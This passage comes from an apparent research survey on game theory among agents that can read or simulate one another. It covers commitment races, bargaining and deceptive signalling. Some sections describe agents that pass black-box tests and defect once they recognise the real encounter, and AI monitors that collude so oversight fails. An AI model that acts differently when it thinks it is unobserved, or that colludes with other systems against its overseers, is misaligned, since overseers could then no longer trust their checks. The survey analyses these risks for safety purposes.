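All these arguments compare dispositions, but an agent eventually has to make a move. By then its partner has made a prediction that the agent can't change, so defecting still scores higher, by 2 points if the partner cooperates. Many critics of Gauthier therefore accept that it can be rational to acquire a cooperative disposition but deny that it is rational to act on it. The objection also weakens the case for acquiring the disposition, because a partner that expects the agent to reason this way will predict defection.

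Gauthier answered that an action is rational if it follows from an intention that it was best to adopt. This changes the standard for judging the action, but the agent can still gain the extra 2 points by abandoning the intention, so it also needs something that makes it carry the intention out.

One reply is for the agent to commit to cooperating, for example by being disposed to feel guilt that outweighs the 2 points it would gain by defecting on a cooperator. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that people should adopt real moral constraints instead of calculating each time. Someone who abhors lying is easier to trust than someone who avoids lying to protect a reputation. The essay suggests that Christiano's rule may have the same weakness, since people may be suspicious of integrity held for purely instrumental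 reasons.

Software agents can make commitments without emotions. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a procedure modelled on disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and each verifies the other's last step before taking its own. For programs, a step could be a line of code that rules out certain strategies. The players alternate because neither wants to give up most of its options before the other has given up any.

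The other reply comes from decision theory. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its choice as evidence of what its partner predicted. It therefore compares 3p with 5 − 4p even at the last moment, and cooperates if p is above 5/7. An agent that follows causal decision theory still defects, as it does against a copy of itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, trace the parallel with Newcomb's problem to papers by Brams in 1975 and Lewis in 1979. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave a second box behind. The player chooses after the predictor has acted.

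In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen defends a third view, that a rational agent can settle on the best overall plan and carry it out without reconsidering at every step, even if a later step would not be the best choice on its own.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing the choice of the person who designs the agent. The designer chooses a policy before the partner reads it, so the choice affects what the partner sees. Causal and evidential decision theory then give the same answer, as long as the agent cannot change its policy afterwards. This seems the right approach for a program that someone writes and then releases. It is less helpful for an agent that keeps learning or reasons afresh about each decision. Ordinary training also may not produce the disposition that the designer wants. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work from 2021 which found that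 a common type of reinforcement learner behaves more like a causal decision theorist, though other learning methods lead to evidential behaviour.

### Changes that a partner cannot detect

A designer can count on an agent's disposition influencing a partner only if the partner's observations depend on that disposition. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise by extending their analysis of programs that read each other's code. In the extension, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief gives a probability to each program the opponent might be. The program works out what it would do against each of these and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least a fixed threshold, called its caution.

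Suppose a version of DupocBot is given the belief that its opponent has a 50% chance of being another DupocBot, a 30% chance of being a program that always cooperates, and a 20% chance of being one that always defects. It would cooperate with the first two, which have a combined probability of 80%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. This version lacks DupocBot's protection against exploitation, because at a caution of 0.8 it cooperates even if the opponent is the defector.

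An undetectable deviation is a change in an agent's behaviour that doesn't change anything its partner observes about it. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move, it could substitute a program that makes that move and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players can do this, and neither chooses its program at random, transparency makes no difference, because the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly the original game's Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises.

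Suppose two programs cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one player replaces its program with one that looks the same to its partner but defects. The partner's belief doesn't change, so it still cooperates, and the player who switched gets 5 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not in equilibrium. One player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation, because that player must defect in any equilibrium, and its partner would then rather defect and get 1 than cooperate and get 0.

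The most practical application is black-box testing, in which the partner cannot look inside the agent but can give it trial inputs and watch what it does. An agent that can recognise the real encounter can cooperate in every trial and then defect in the real one. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the agent cannot distinguish real inputs from test inputs. They note that the same concern arises with AI systems that can recognise when they are being evaluated.

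Testing can still work if the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the agent always recognises the real encounter but sometimes mistakes a trial for it and defects, and its partner defects against any agent that fails a trial. If s is the chance of passing every trial, a cheat averages 5s + (1 − s), or 1 + 4s, compared with 3 for an honest agent. Cheating therefore pays if s is above one half. With one trial, this means cheating pays if the agent's chance of making the mistake is below 50%. With ten trials, the chance must be below about 7% on each. If the agent never makes the mistake, adding more trials doesn't help.

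### Thresholds in a library of eight programs

The theorem covers cases where a partner can learn nothing useful. To find out how much a partner has to learn before cooperation becomes possible, Duclaux and colleagues varied the beliefs they gave their eight programs. They built these beliefs from either behavioural signals, which gave more weight to programs that acted like the true opponent when playing the members of the library, or syntactic signals, which gave more weight to programs whose code was structured like the opponent's.

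Transparency here is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. At 0 the signal gives no information, and at 1 it identifies the opponent. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as there would be among three equally likely programs. The table gives the lowest transparency, to the nearest 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

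| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The same happened at the other levels of caution. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling between programs and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium above the threshold, but no simulated population ended there.

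Cooperation at a caution of 1 required full transparency partly because of how the researchers built the beliefs. With anything less than full transparency, every belief gave at least a little weight to all eight programs, including the one that always defects, so a conditional cooperator that demanded certainty could never cooperate.

The two columns also show that cooperation depends on more than the amount of information. At a caution of 0.5, the syntactic signal could be less informative than the behavioural one and still support cooperation, but at 0.8 it had to be more informative. Both signals are measured by how well they identify the opponent, whereas a program's decision depends on whether the opponent is one it should cooperate with. Telling two reliable cooperators apart, for example, removes some uncertainty but doesn't help with that decision.

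These results are severely limited by the use of only eight programs. In the simulations, no player could write a new program that imitated a cooperator's code, or its behaviour against the other seven, and then defected. In an open setting, designers would have a strong incentive to do this, and the more convincing the imitation, the closer the game would be to one with undetectable deviations. All programs in a simulation also had the same level of caution, and the transparency measure gives all eight the same prior probability.

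The single threshold also depends on the unproved convention about proof length that affects DupocBot's encounters with DBot and EBot. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appeared in bands of low transparency, separated from the upper range by gaps with no such equilibria. The general finding that programs with more information about each other can sustain more cooperation is therefore much better supported than any particular number in the table. Duclaux and colleagues regard this finding as a warning, because some AI safety methods rely on agents checking one another, and cooperation between those agents would be collusion.

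### Cooperating with similar agents

A partner may need much less information than a list of the agent's possible programs. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each agent sees only one number, which measures how differently the two agents' policies make the present decision. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

The simplest example uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each player submits a threshold for its agent. Each agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent, and cooperates if this total is no greater than its own threshold.

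If both thresholds are 1, there is no gap between them and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.8 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.2, so its agent cooperates only 60% of the time. The other agent also sees the gap, so it cooperates only 80% of the time. The player who lowered its threshold loses 0.6 points from the partner's defections and gains 0.4 from its own, so it averages 2.8 instead of 3. Raising the threshold above 1 also creates a gap and gains nothing, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

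Two players are also in equilibrium if they submit any other shared threshold between 0 and 1, or if both always defect. The shape of the noise also matters. If the payoff is 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for defecting on a cooperator, and the noise follows a bell curve, both thresholds have to be at or below the centre of the curve, so the agents cooperate at most half the time even though they are exact copies.

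Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a signal with only two values can support all the cooperative outcomes that full transparency allows. These include unequal outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. But the measure has to be strange, counting two different policies as similar and a policy as different from its own copy.

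With more natural measures, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, roughly because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The proof requires each player's move to add a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The standard payoffs do not meet this condition, since defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

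To test whether agents could learn to cooperate in this way, the researchers trained small neural networks on a more complicated one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network's move was a mathematical function instead of one of two options, and how cooperative it was depended on how close it was to a fixed target. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. When two networks started at random and took turns learning to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. A network has no reason to cooperate with similar partners until its partner does the same, and it is unlikely to find this policy by chance.

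The result changed when each network first trained separately to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. When pairs of these networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs were usually close.

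The early training gave the networks a large part of the solution. They cooperated almost fully at first but quickly unlearned some of this as each adjusted to the other. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that a random opponent is easy to tell apart from a copy. An opponent trained to be uncooperative may look much more like a copy, and a network that had the early training might cooperate with it by mistake.

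Agents that run on the same language model can still have different policies, even though they seem like natural candidates for this kind of cooperation. Two copies with different instructions may behave alike in most situations but differently in the one that matters. If the measure of similarity misses that difference, the player with the less cooperative instructions can deviate without being detected. Telling agents what kind of partner they have may not be enough either. Weis and colleagues told learners that they were facing another learner, but this label gave them no information about what the other would do, and they ended up defecting.

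## When being readable makes things worse

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has a reason to cooperate once its partner can read it accurately enough. In other games, the partner may use what it learns to beat the agent, or may have to give way because of it. Even when accurate reading leads two agents to cooperate, their cooperation may harm people outside the game.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

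In matching pennies, the agent and its partner each choose heads or tails. The partner wins 1 point from the agent if the choices match and loses 1 to it if they differ. An agent that chooses at random, with equal probabilities, scores 0 on average against any partner that can't learn its choices in advance. If the partner can learn them, it matches every time and the agent loses 1 point a round.

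In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up points to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. They proved that when one player's gain is always the other's loss, the option to simulate never helps the simulated player or harms the simulator. In matching pennies, a player who simulates wins 1 point, while one who guesses against a random choice gains nothing on average, so simulating is worthwhile if it takes less than 1 point.

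The risk of being readable depends heavily on what the partner can read. In matching pennies, learning that an agent plays heads half the time doesn't help the partner, which needs to know how the coin will land. A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), examines a simulator that learns only the probabilities. An agent can then reveal its whole policy and still be safe in matching pennies, as long as nobody else can predict its random numbers. A program lacks this protection if the partner can reproduce its random numbers.

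### Chicken: when the reader has to give way

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The agent's payoffs come first:

| | Partner swerves | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and a third in which both choose at random. If the partner swerves with probability q, the agent averages 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q by swerving and 4q by going straight. These are equal when q is one half, in which case each driver averages 2 points and they crash a quarter of the time.

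Now suppose the partner can see the agent's move before choosing its own. The result depends on whether the agent takes advantage of this.

| What the partner sees | What the agent does | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chooses at random, as the partner does | 2 | 2 |
| The agent's move | Keeps choosing at random | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The agent's move | Always goes straight | 4 | 1 |

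If the agent keeps choosing at random, both drivers gain, because the partner sees each move and does the opposite, so they never crash. But an agent that knows its partner will see its move does better by always going straight. The partner can then only choose between 1 point and a crash, so it swerves. The agent gains from being readable, but the partner ends up with half of what it averaged before it could read the agent.

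The 2023 paper has a simpler example of a reader that loses. Again, the agent's payoffs come first:

| | Partner plays up | Partner plays down |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays left** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent plays right** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the agent whatever the partner does, so the partner expects left and plays down, which gives the agent 1 and the partner 2. If the agent knows that its partner will see its move before choosing, it plays right instead, because the partner's best reply is then up, which gives the agent 2 and the partner 1.

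The partner can avoid this by not looking only if the agent believes it won't look. Kovařík and colleagues found that when looking is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If somebody pays the partner to look, it always will, and only the outcome that is worse for the partner remains an equilibrium.

### Paying to check a partner

Simulation is most useful when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. In the 2023 paper's main example, a saver can hand her $100,000 to a company's AI system. If the system cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and the company takes $150,000. Without simulation, she expects it to defect and keeps her money in the bank.

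Suppose she can pay $7,000 to have a programmer simulate the system and see what it will do. She and the company still could not settle into a pattern where she always checks and the company always cooperates. If the company always cooperated, she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and the company would then gain by defecting.

The saver and the company can settle into an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the company defects with probability d, the saver gains an average of 25 − 125d thousand dollars by trusting blindly and 18 − 25d thousand by checking first. These are equal when d is 7%. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating. If it defects, it gets $150,000 when the saver doesn't check and nothing when she does, so it does equally well either way if she trusts blindly one time in six. In this equilibrium, the saver gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000,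 while both would get nothing if she refused to deal.

If checking cost less, the company would defect less often, but the saver wouldn't check more often. She has to check five times in six to keep the company indifferent, and that share depends on the company's payoffs, not on the price of checking. At a price of $1,000, d falls to 1% and the saver's average rises to $23,750. Above $20,000, checking costs too much to support any trust. At any positive price, there is still an equilibrium in which the company defects and the saver refuses to deal without checking.

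Kovařík and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of such trust games, simulation that takes few resources makes possible an outcome that is better for both players. Simulation can also help in Stag Hunt. If the partner is certain to simulate the agent, the agent can safely hunt stag because it knows the partner will see this and join in.

But these results assume that the simulator learns the agent's actual move. In the 2024 paper, the simulator learns only how often the agent will cooperate, and the benefit disappears from the simple trust game. In that version, trusting the agent earns each side $20,000 if the agent cooperates and costs the investor $100,000 if it doesn't. An agent that always cooperates could cut its rate to 99%, and an investor who had checked would still trust it. It could keep cutting until it cooperated only five times in six, when the investor's average gain from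 trusting it would be zero. That would leave nothing to cover the cost of checking, so she wouldn't check. Without checks, the agent would always defect, so she wouldn't trust it.

Trust can recover if the investor also has a safer option, such as partial trust, which earns each side $10,000 if the agent cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it doesn't. The agent then has a reason to cooperate about 88% of the time, because if it cooperated less often, she would switch from full to partial trust and it would earn less. With checks costing $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which the agent adopts that policy with 92% probability and otherwise always defects. The investor sometimes checks and sometimes trusts it partially without checking. She averages about $3,400 and the agent about $17,200.

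Simulation can also prevent cooperation that would have happened without it. In another example from 2023, two partners can start a business worth 100 points to each. The second puts its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Without simulation, the first partner won't try to guess the password because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to prison. If it can easily simulate the second partner, it can learn the password and take the money. The second partner expects this and declines to start the business, so neither earns the 100 points.

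A simulator that learns only an agent's probabilities can't discover a password chosen at random. The same uncertainty that stopped the investor from trusting an agent therefore protects the business partner from theft. Kovařík and colleagues used this to show that, in some games, learning only an agent's probabilities helps both sides, while learning its exact moves does not. They also proved that working out whether simulation helps is computationally hard in general, so designers can't expect a simple rule that covers every game.

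### Racing to commit

An agent in chicken gets a payoff of 4 only if its partner sees its commitment in time to react. A driver might throw her steering wheel out the window to show the other driver that she can't swerve. But if both drivers do this before either sees the other do it, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents that care only about consequences can be drawn into races to commit first. They will threaten others whenever they expect it to work, and give in to any threat that is credible enough. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. The order in which the agents learn about each other matters, not the clock time at which they commit. An agent that thinks longer may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought enough.

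With the payoffs above, the opportunity to commit can leave both drivers worse off. Suppose each driver can secretly disable its steering before they meet, and each can then see whether the other has done so. If only one has, it gets 4, and the other swerves and gets 1. If both have, they crash and get 0. If neither has, they choose at random and average 2. When the other driver commits with probability r, committing is worth 4(1 − r) and waiting is worth r + 2(1 − r), or 2 − r. These are equal when r is 2/3. In that equilibrium, each driver averages 1.33 instead of 2, and the chance of a crash rises from 25% to about 47%. The drivers can avoid this if they have some way to settle which of them commits, but each would prefer to be the one who does.

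Agents may also clash because each has committed to what it considers fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but use different theories of fair bargaining to decide what counts as bullying. Suppose they have ten hours of computing time to share, and the second system can use only five. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each system five hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same proportion of the most it could get, which is six hours and 40 minutes for the first and three hours and 20 minutes for the second. If each has committed to the theory that favours it, their demands add up to 11 hours and 40 minutes, and each regards the other as a bully.

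One objection is that damaging threats are fairly rare among people, who have reputations to protect and usually can't bind themselves for life. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a lasting commitment by changing its own code, and that others might find the commitment easier to verify. His argument is about what advanced agents could do and doesn't show that current ones behave this way. He also says he is uncertain how serious the problem is.

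Another possible defence is for an agent to make its own commitment before modelling its partner, so that the partner's commitment can't sway it. The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally relied on this idea, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining proposal aimed only to stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Refusing to look at the other player can fail in chicken, because two drivers who both do so can both go straight.

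### Conditional commitments and their limits

A commitment is less dangerous if it depends on what the other side does. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and Nigel Howard's 1971 analysis of games where one player at a time could make its choice depend on the other's. With programs that read each other, both players can do this. For example, a driver's program could swerve if the other program is an exact copy and go straight otherwise. Two copies get 3 each. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the other car goes straight. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit this program.

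But a failure to match is worse in chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copy-checking programs with slightly different texts would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 1 each, the same as if they hadn't read each other. In chicken, they would crash and get 0.

A milder threat reduces this danger. Suppose the program goes straight only a quarter of the time when it meets a stranger. A stranger that always goes straight then averages 3, no more than it would have got by submitting a copy of the program, and one that always swerves averages 2.5. Mutual swerving is still an equilibrium, and two programs that fail to recognise each other now average about 2.6 instead of 0. But the milder threat cannot deter a stranger that has already committed to going straight. Against such a stranger, the program averages only 0.75, less than the 1 point it would get by always swerving.

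*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out that most research on programs of this kind has studied their equilibria and neglected what happens when players fail to reach the same one. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement for such failures. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes it as a restriction on commitments that is guaranteed not to harm any party.

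For example, both drivers' programs might brake at the last moment whenever they would otherwise crash, so that each driver gets 0.5 instead of 0. Neither driver can lose by this if they go straight no more often than before. But a milder collision also makes going straight less risky. If the drivers take that into account, then in the equilibrium where both choose at random, they swerve only a third of the time, and their average payoff falls from 2 to 1.67. The guarantee therefore holds only if agents bargain as they would have without the brakes.

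Drivers could also take turns giving up options, as in the disarmament procedure that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe. But in chicken, a driver that gives up going straight before the other has given up anything will get a payoff of 1. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that in some games, no sequence of steps reaches a good outcome. A waiting period before commitments become binding would give both sides time to notice a clash, but each might then wait for the other to back down.

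### Private information in bargaining

An agent may also have facts to hide, such as the most it is willing to pay. Suppose a seller has an item that cost it 40 and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 60 or 75. Asking 60 earns the seller 20 for certain, while asking 75 earns 35 half the time, or 17.5 on average. So the seller asks 60, and a buyer with a limit of 75 gains 15. If the seller could read that limit, it would ask 75 and the buyer would gain nothing.

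Secrecy can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. If the higher limit is 90, the seller asks 90, because that earns it 25 on average. A buyer with a limit of 60 then walks away, although both would have gained from a sale at any price between 40 and 60. This problem isn't limited to take-it-or-leave-it offers. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that bargaining between people with private valuations can't, in general, guarantee every worthwhile deal.

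Buyers might solve this by proving their limits. But if buyers with low limits can prove them and have a reason to, the seller will assume that a silent buyer has a high limit. In many settings this process, called unravelling, leads players to act as if everyone had disclosed everything. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study cases where unravelling fails because proving one fact would expose another.

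In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Country A offers to divide it, and country B can accept the offer or fight. A doesn't know how strong B's army is. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A could attack that point if it knew the location. Inspectors who came to verify B's strength would find the weak point too.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 points and each side loses 10 by going to war. B wins 80% of the time if it is strong and 20% if it is weak, and A considers both equally likely. A strong B expects 70 points from war, and a weak one expects 10. If A offers 70, either type accepts and A keeps 30. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which leaves A with 90 or an expected 10, an average of 50. A therefore offers 10, and there is a war whenever B is strong.

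Both sides would like to avoid that war, since A would rather keep 30 points than get 10 by fighting. But suppose B would lose 15 points if A attacked the weak point. If a strong B let the inspectors in, A would offer it 70, the least it would accept, and then attack, leaving B with 55. B therefore does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that specifies when it will reveal its information and what it will do afterwards. B's device opens the country to inspection only if A's device commits A to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. If A submits any other device, B reveals nothing. In the example, a strong B could receive 80 points and A 20, each 10 more than it would expect from war.

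They prove that such devices can support any outcome, including efficient ones, in which each player, whatever its private information, gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it and told it nothing. In earlier theory without verified disclosure, an outcome also had to give players an incentive to report honestly, which ruled out some of these outcomes.

However, the devices make a better deal possible without guaranteeing it. Any division that gives a strong B between 70 and 90 points is at least as good as war for both sides, so they can still fight over which division to choose. The method also requires proof that the disclosed facts are true, and a commitment that still holds after A learns where the weak point is. DiGiovanni and Clifton said in 2023 that existing systems lacked these abilities, and offered their result as an ideal to work towards. Their first version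 also requires each device to recognise the other players' exact devices. They avoid this with programs that extend Oesterheld's simulator, but the resulting equilibrium is only approximate.

### When cooperation harms others

All of these comparisons count only the players' own payoffs, not the effects on others. Customers, for instance, want firms to compete on price, and Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that pricing algorithms may learn to collude. If two such algorithms could read each other's code, each could keep its price high only if the other did the same. They wouldn't need the repeated dealings that usually let firms punish a competitor for cutting prices.

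Some AI safety methods also depend on agents not cooperating. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. In other methods, one system monitors another's work. Suppose two systems check each other and each earns a reward for reporting the other's faults, but both would do better if neither reported than if both did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means that neither system reports faults, so oversight fails. Duclaux and colleagues define collusion here as coordination that benefits the agents but defeats the purpose of the safety method. They cite the July 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents collaborated towards a shared goal even when this appeared to be against their individual interests.

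An overseer would therefore want to prevent the conditions that support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should decide deliberately what agents can learn about one another.

That is difficult to arrange, because an overseer also wants to read the agents. Other agents can read any code that is public. The donors who insisted on seeing the charitable funds' code helped the funds to cooperate, and customers who made the same demand of two competing sellers might help them to fix prices. Giving access only to an auditor would avoid this, but two copies of the same model might still be able to predict each other, and even different models could learn about each other from messages and past behaviour.

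The evidence for restricting what agents know about each other is still weak. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to encourage collusion among leading language models too, but their evidence comes from the eight-program simulations, which had no overseer who could use transparency to detect and punish collusion. In a real system, the information that helps two agents collude may also help someone catch them, and the simulations can't show which effect would be larger.

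## False models: deceiving a partner and detecting deception

An agent that knows how its partner draws conclusions from behaviour can act in ways that lead the partner to a false conclusion, without saying anything untrue. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as stating something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. A house buyer who lingers over the worse of two houses has stated nothing, but the seller may still wrongly conclude that she prefers it.

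To deceive a partner in this way, an agent needs one more order of theory of mind than the partner has. The partner infers what the agent wants from its actions, and the agent chooses actions that will lead the partner to a false inference. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) presents a game small enough to follow this process step by step.

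### A buyer that hides what it likes

A buyer stands between an apple stall and an orange stall. The values it places on the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances to the stalls, and it loses 1 point for each step. The seller initially considers every split of the 10 points of value equally likely. It watches the buyer walk to one stall and eat the fruit there, then sets prices, which also add up to 10, for a second purchase.

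An order-0 buyer ignores the seller and picks the apple if it is worth more than the walk. An order-1 seller that sees this buyer walk 8 steps for an apple infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8.

An order-2 buyer works out what the seller will infer from its choice before it moves. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If buyers always take the better option, an order-1 seller who sees the buyer choose the apple can infer only that the buyer values it at more than 1. If the seller then prices the apple at m, its expected revenue is (10 − m)(2m − 1)/9, which is highest when m is 5.25, leaving the orange priced at 4.75.

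| First choice | Value minus distance | Price of the orange afterwards | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple | −0.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.25 |

The buyer gives up 1 point at the first stall and saves 4.25 on the second purchase. At these distances, every order-2 buyer does best to choose the apple, whichever fruit it prefers, so its choice reveals nothing about its preference. The simulated buyers, which made occasional random errors, behaved this way when the nearer fruit was up to about 2 steps away. At longer distances, their choices depended on how much they valued the apple. With the apple 7 steps away, they favoured it only if it was worth at least 7.5.

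An order-3 seller expects this, so it ignores the choice of a very near fruit and prices both fruits equally. It still learns a lot when a buyer walks a long way for an apple, because a buyer hiding its tastes would have gone to the nearer stall.

Scepticism recovers little of the seller's loss in the example above. With the apple 1 step away, an order-1 seller averages 5.41 points from order-0 buyers. Against order-2 buyers, the order-1 seller averages 4.99 and a sceptical order-3 seller averages 5. Once all buyers make the same choice, no seller can work out their preferences from it, so a sceptical seller can only avoid drawing the wrong conclusion.

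An order-4 buyer gained little from its extra depth. Alon and colleagues found that it mostly had to copy the order-2 buyer, because the sceptical seller would otherwise charge too much for the fruit the buyer preferred. This resembles the diminishing returns in de Weerd and colleagues' negotiations.

### Passing for a random sender

In the buying game, the deceiver acts once before the seller responds. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses a repeated ultimatum game, where a deceiver has to keep up the deception. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

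An order-1 receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are hagglers, which start by offering nothing, then offer more after a rejection and less after an acceptance. One haggler always keeps at least 10% of the money, and the other at least 50%. The receiver's best reply to a haggler is to keep rejecting until the offers stop improving. Rejecting a random sender's offers is pointless, because its offers don't depend on the receiver's replies.

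An order-2 sender therefore imitates the random type. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a haggler would almost never do, and then drops to the lowest offer the receiver will take. Suppose it offers 0.3 once and 0.1 in the other eleven rounds. With eleven possible offers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a random sender produces this sequence with probability (1/11)¹², the same as any other sequence. The hagglers are far less likely to produce it, so the receiver stays convinced that the sender is random. Bayes's rule only compares the types on the receiver's list with one another, so the receiver can't use it to tell that none of them fits.

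These totals illustrate what is at stake for a receiver that will accept any amount:

| Sender | Course of the game | Sender's total | Receiver's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggler that insists on half | Six rejections, then six even splits | 3 | 3 |
| Truly random | Receiver accepts every offer | 6 on average | 6 on average |
| Order-2 sender posing as random | Offers 0.3 once, then 0.1 eleven times | 10.6 | 1.4 |

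An order-3 receiver recognizes the sender's deception and responds with its own. A receiver that would accept any offer rejects low ones as though its minimum were 0.35. This led the greedier of the two order-2 senders to offer more, but never above 0.4, so the sender kept an advantage.

### When suspicion misfires

The order-3 receiver's deeper reasoning slows it down when its partner is simple. It took five rounds on average to accept that a truly random sender was random, compared with two for an order-1 receiver, though the delay did it little harm.

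The order-3 receiver did much worse against hagglers. It expects either a random sender or a deceiver that opens generously in order to look random. A haggler opens by offering nothing, which doesn't fit the deceiver, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts most of its offers. The haggler then has no reason to improve its offers, so the receiver never sees the improvement that would correct its mistake. An order-1 receiver would have rejected the first few offers and ended up with about half the money.

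Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia, in which people see hostile plans in innocent behaviour. The receiver is slow to recognise random senders, which fits that description. The more damaging mistake fits less well, because the receiver loses by being too docile towards a sender it believes has no plan. All the players were simulated, so the link to patients is still a hypothesis.

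The mistake comes from assuming that a partner always reasons exactly one order below the agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents can also consider partners at lower orders. A receiver built that way could keep the hagglers on its list, though it would need more computation. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon says the next goal is to build agents that adjust their depth of reasoning to the partner and the situation.

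### Noticing that no model fits

A shallow receiver can't represent an order-2 sender, but it can notice that the sender is behaving unlike any type it knows. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) turned this into a defence in *ℵ-IPOMDP*. They compare it to an ant colony with a parasite that looks like an ant but eats instead of working, so the guards can tell something is wrong without knowing what the intruder is.

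In the ultimatum game, the receiver follows these steps in each round:

1. It takes each type of sender on its list and simulates many sequences of offers that this type might have made so far.
2. It compresses the real sequence and the simulated ones with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, the type fails.
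3. It compares its actual earnings with its earnings in the simulations. If they are unusually high or low, the type fails.
4. It crosses off any type that has failed either test, and never puts it back.
5. If no type is left, it rejects every offer for the rest of the game.

The order-2 sender's eleven identical offers would fail the second step, because a truly random sender would make the same offer eleven times in a row about once in 26 billion attempts.

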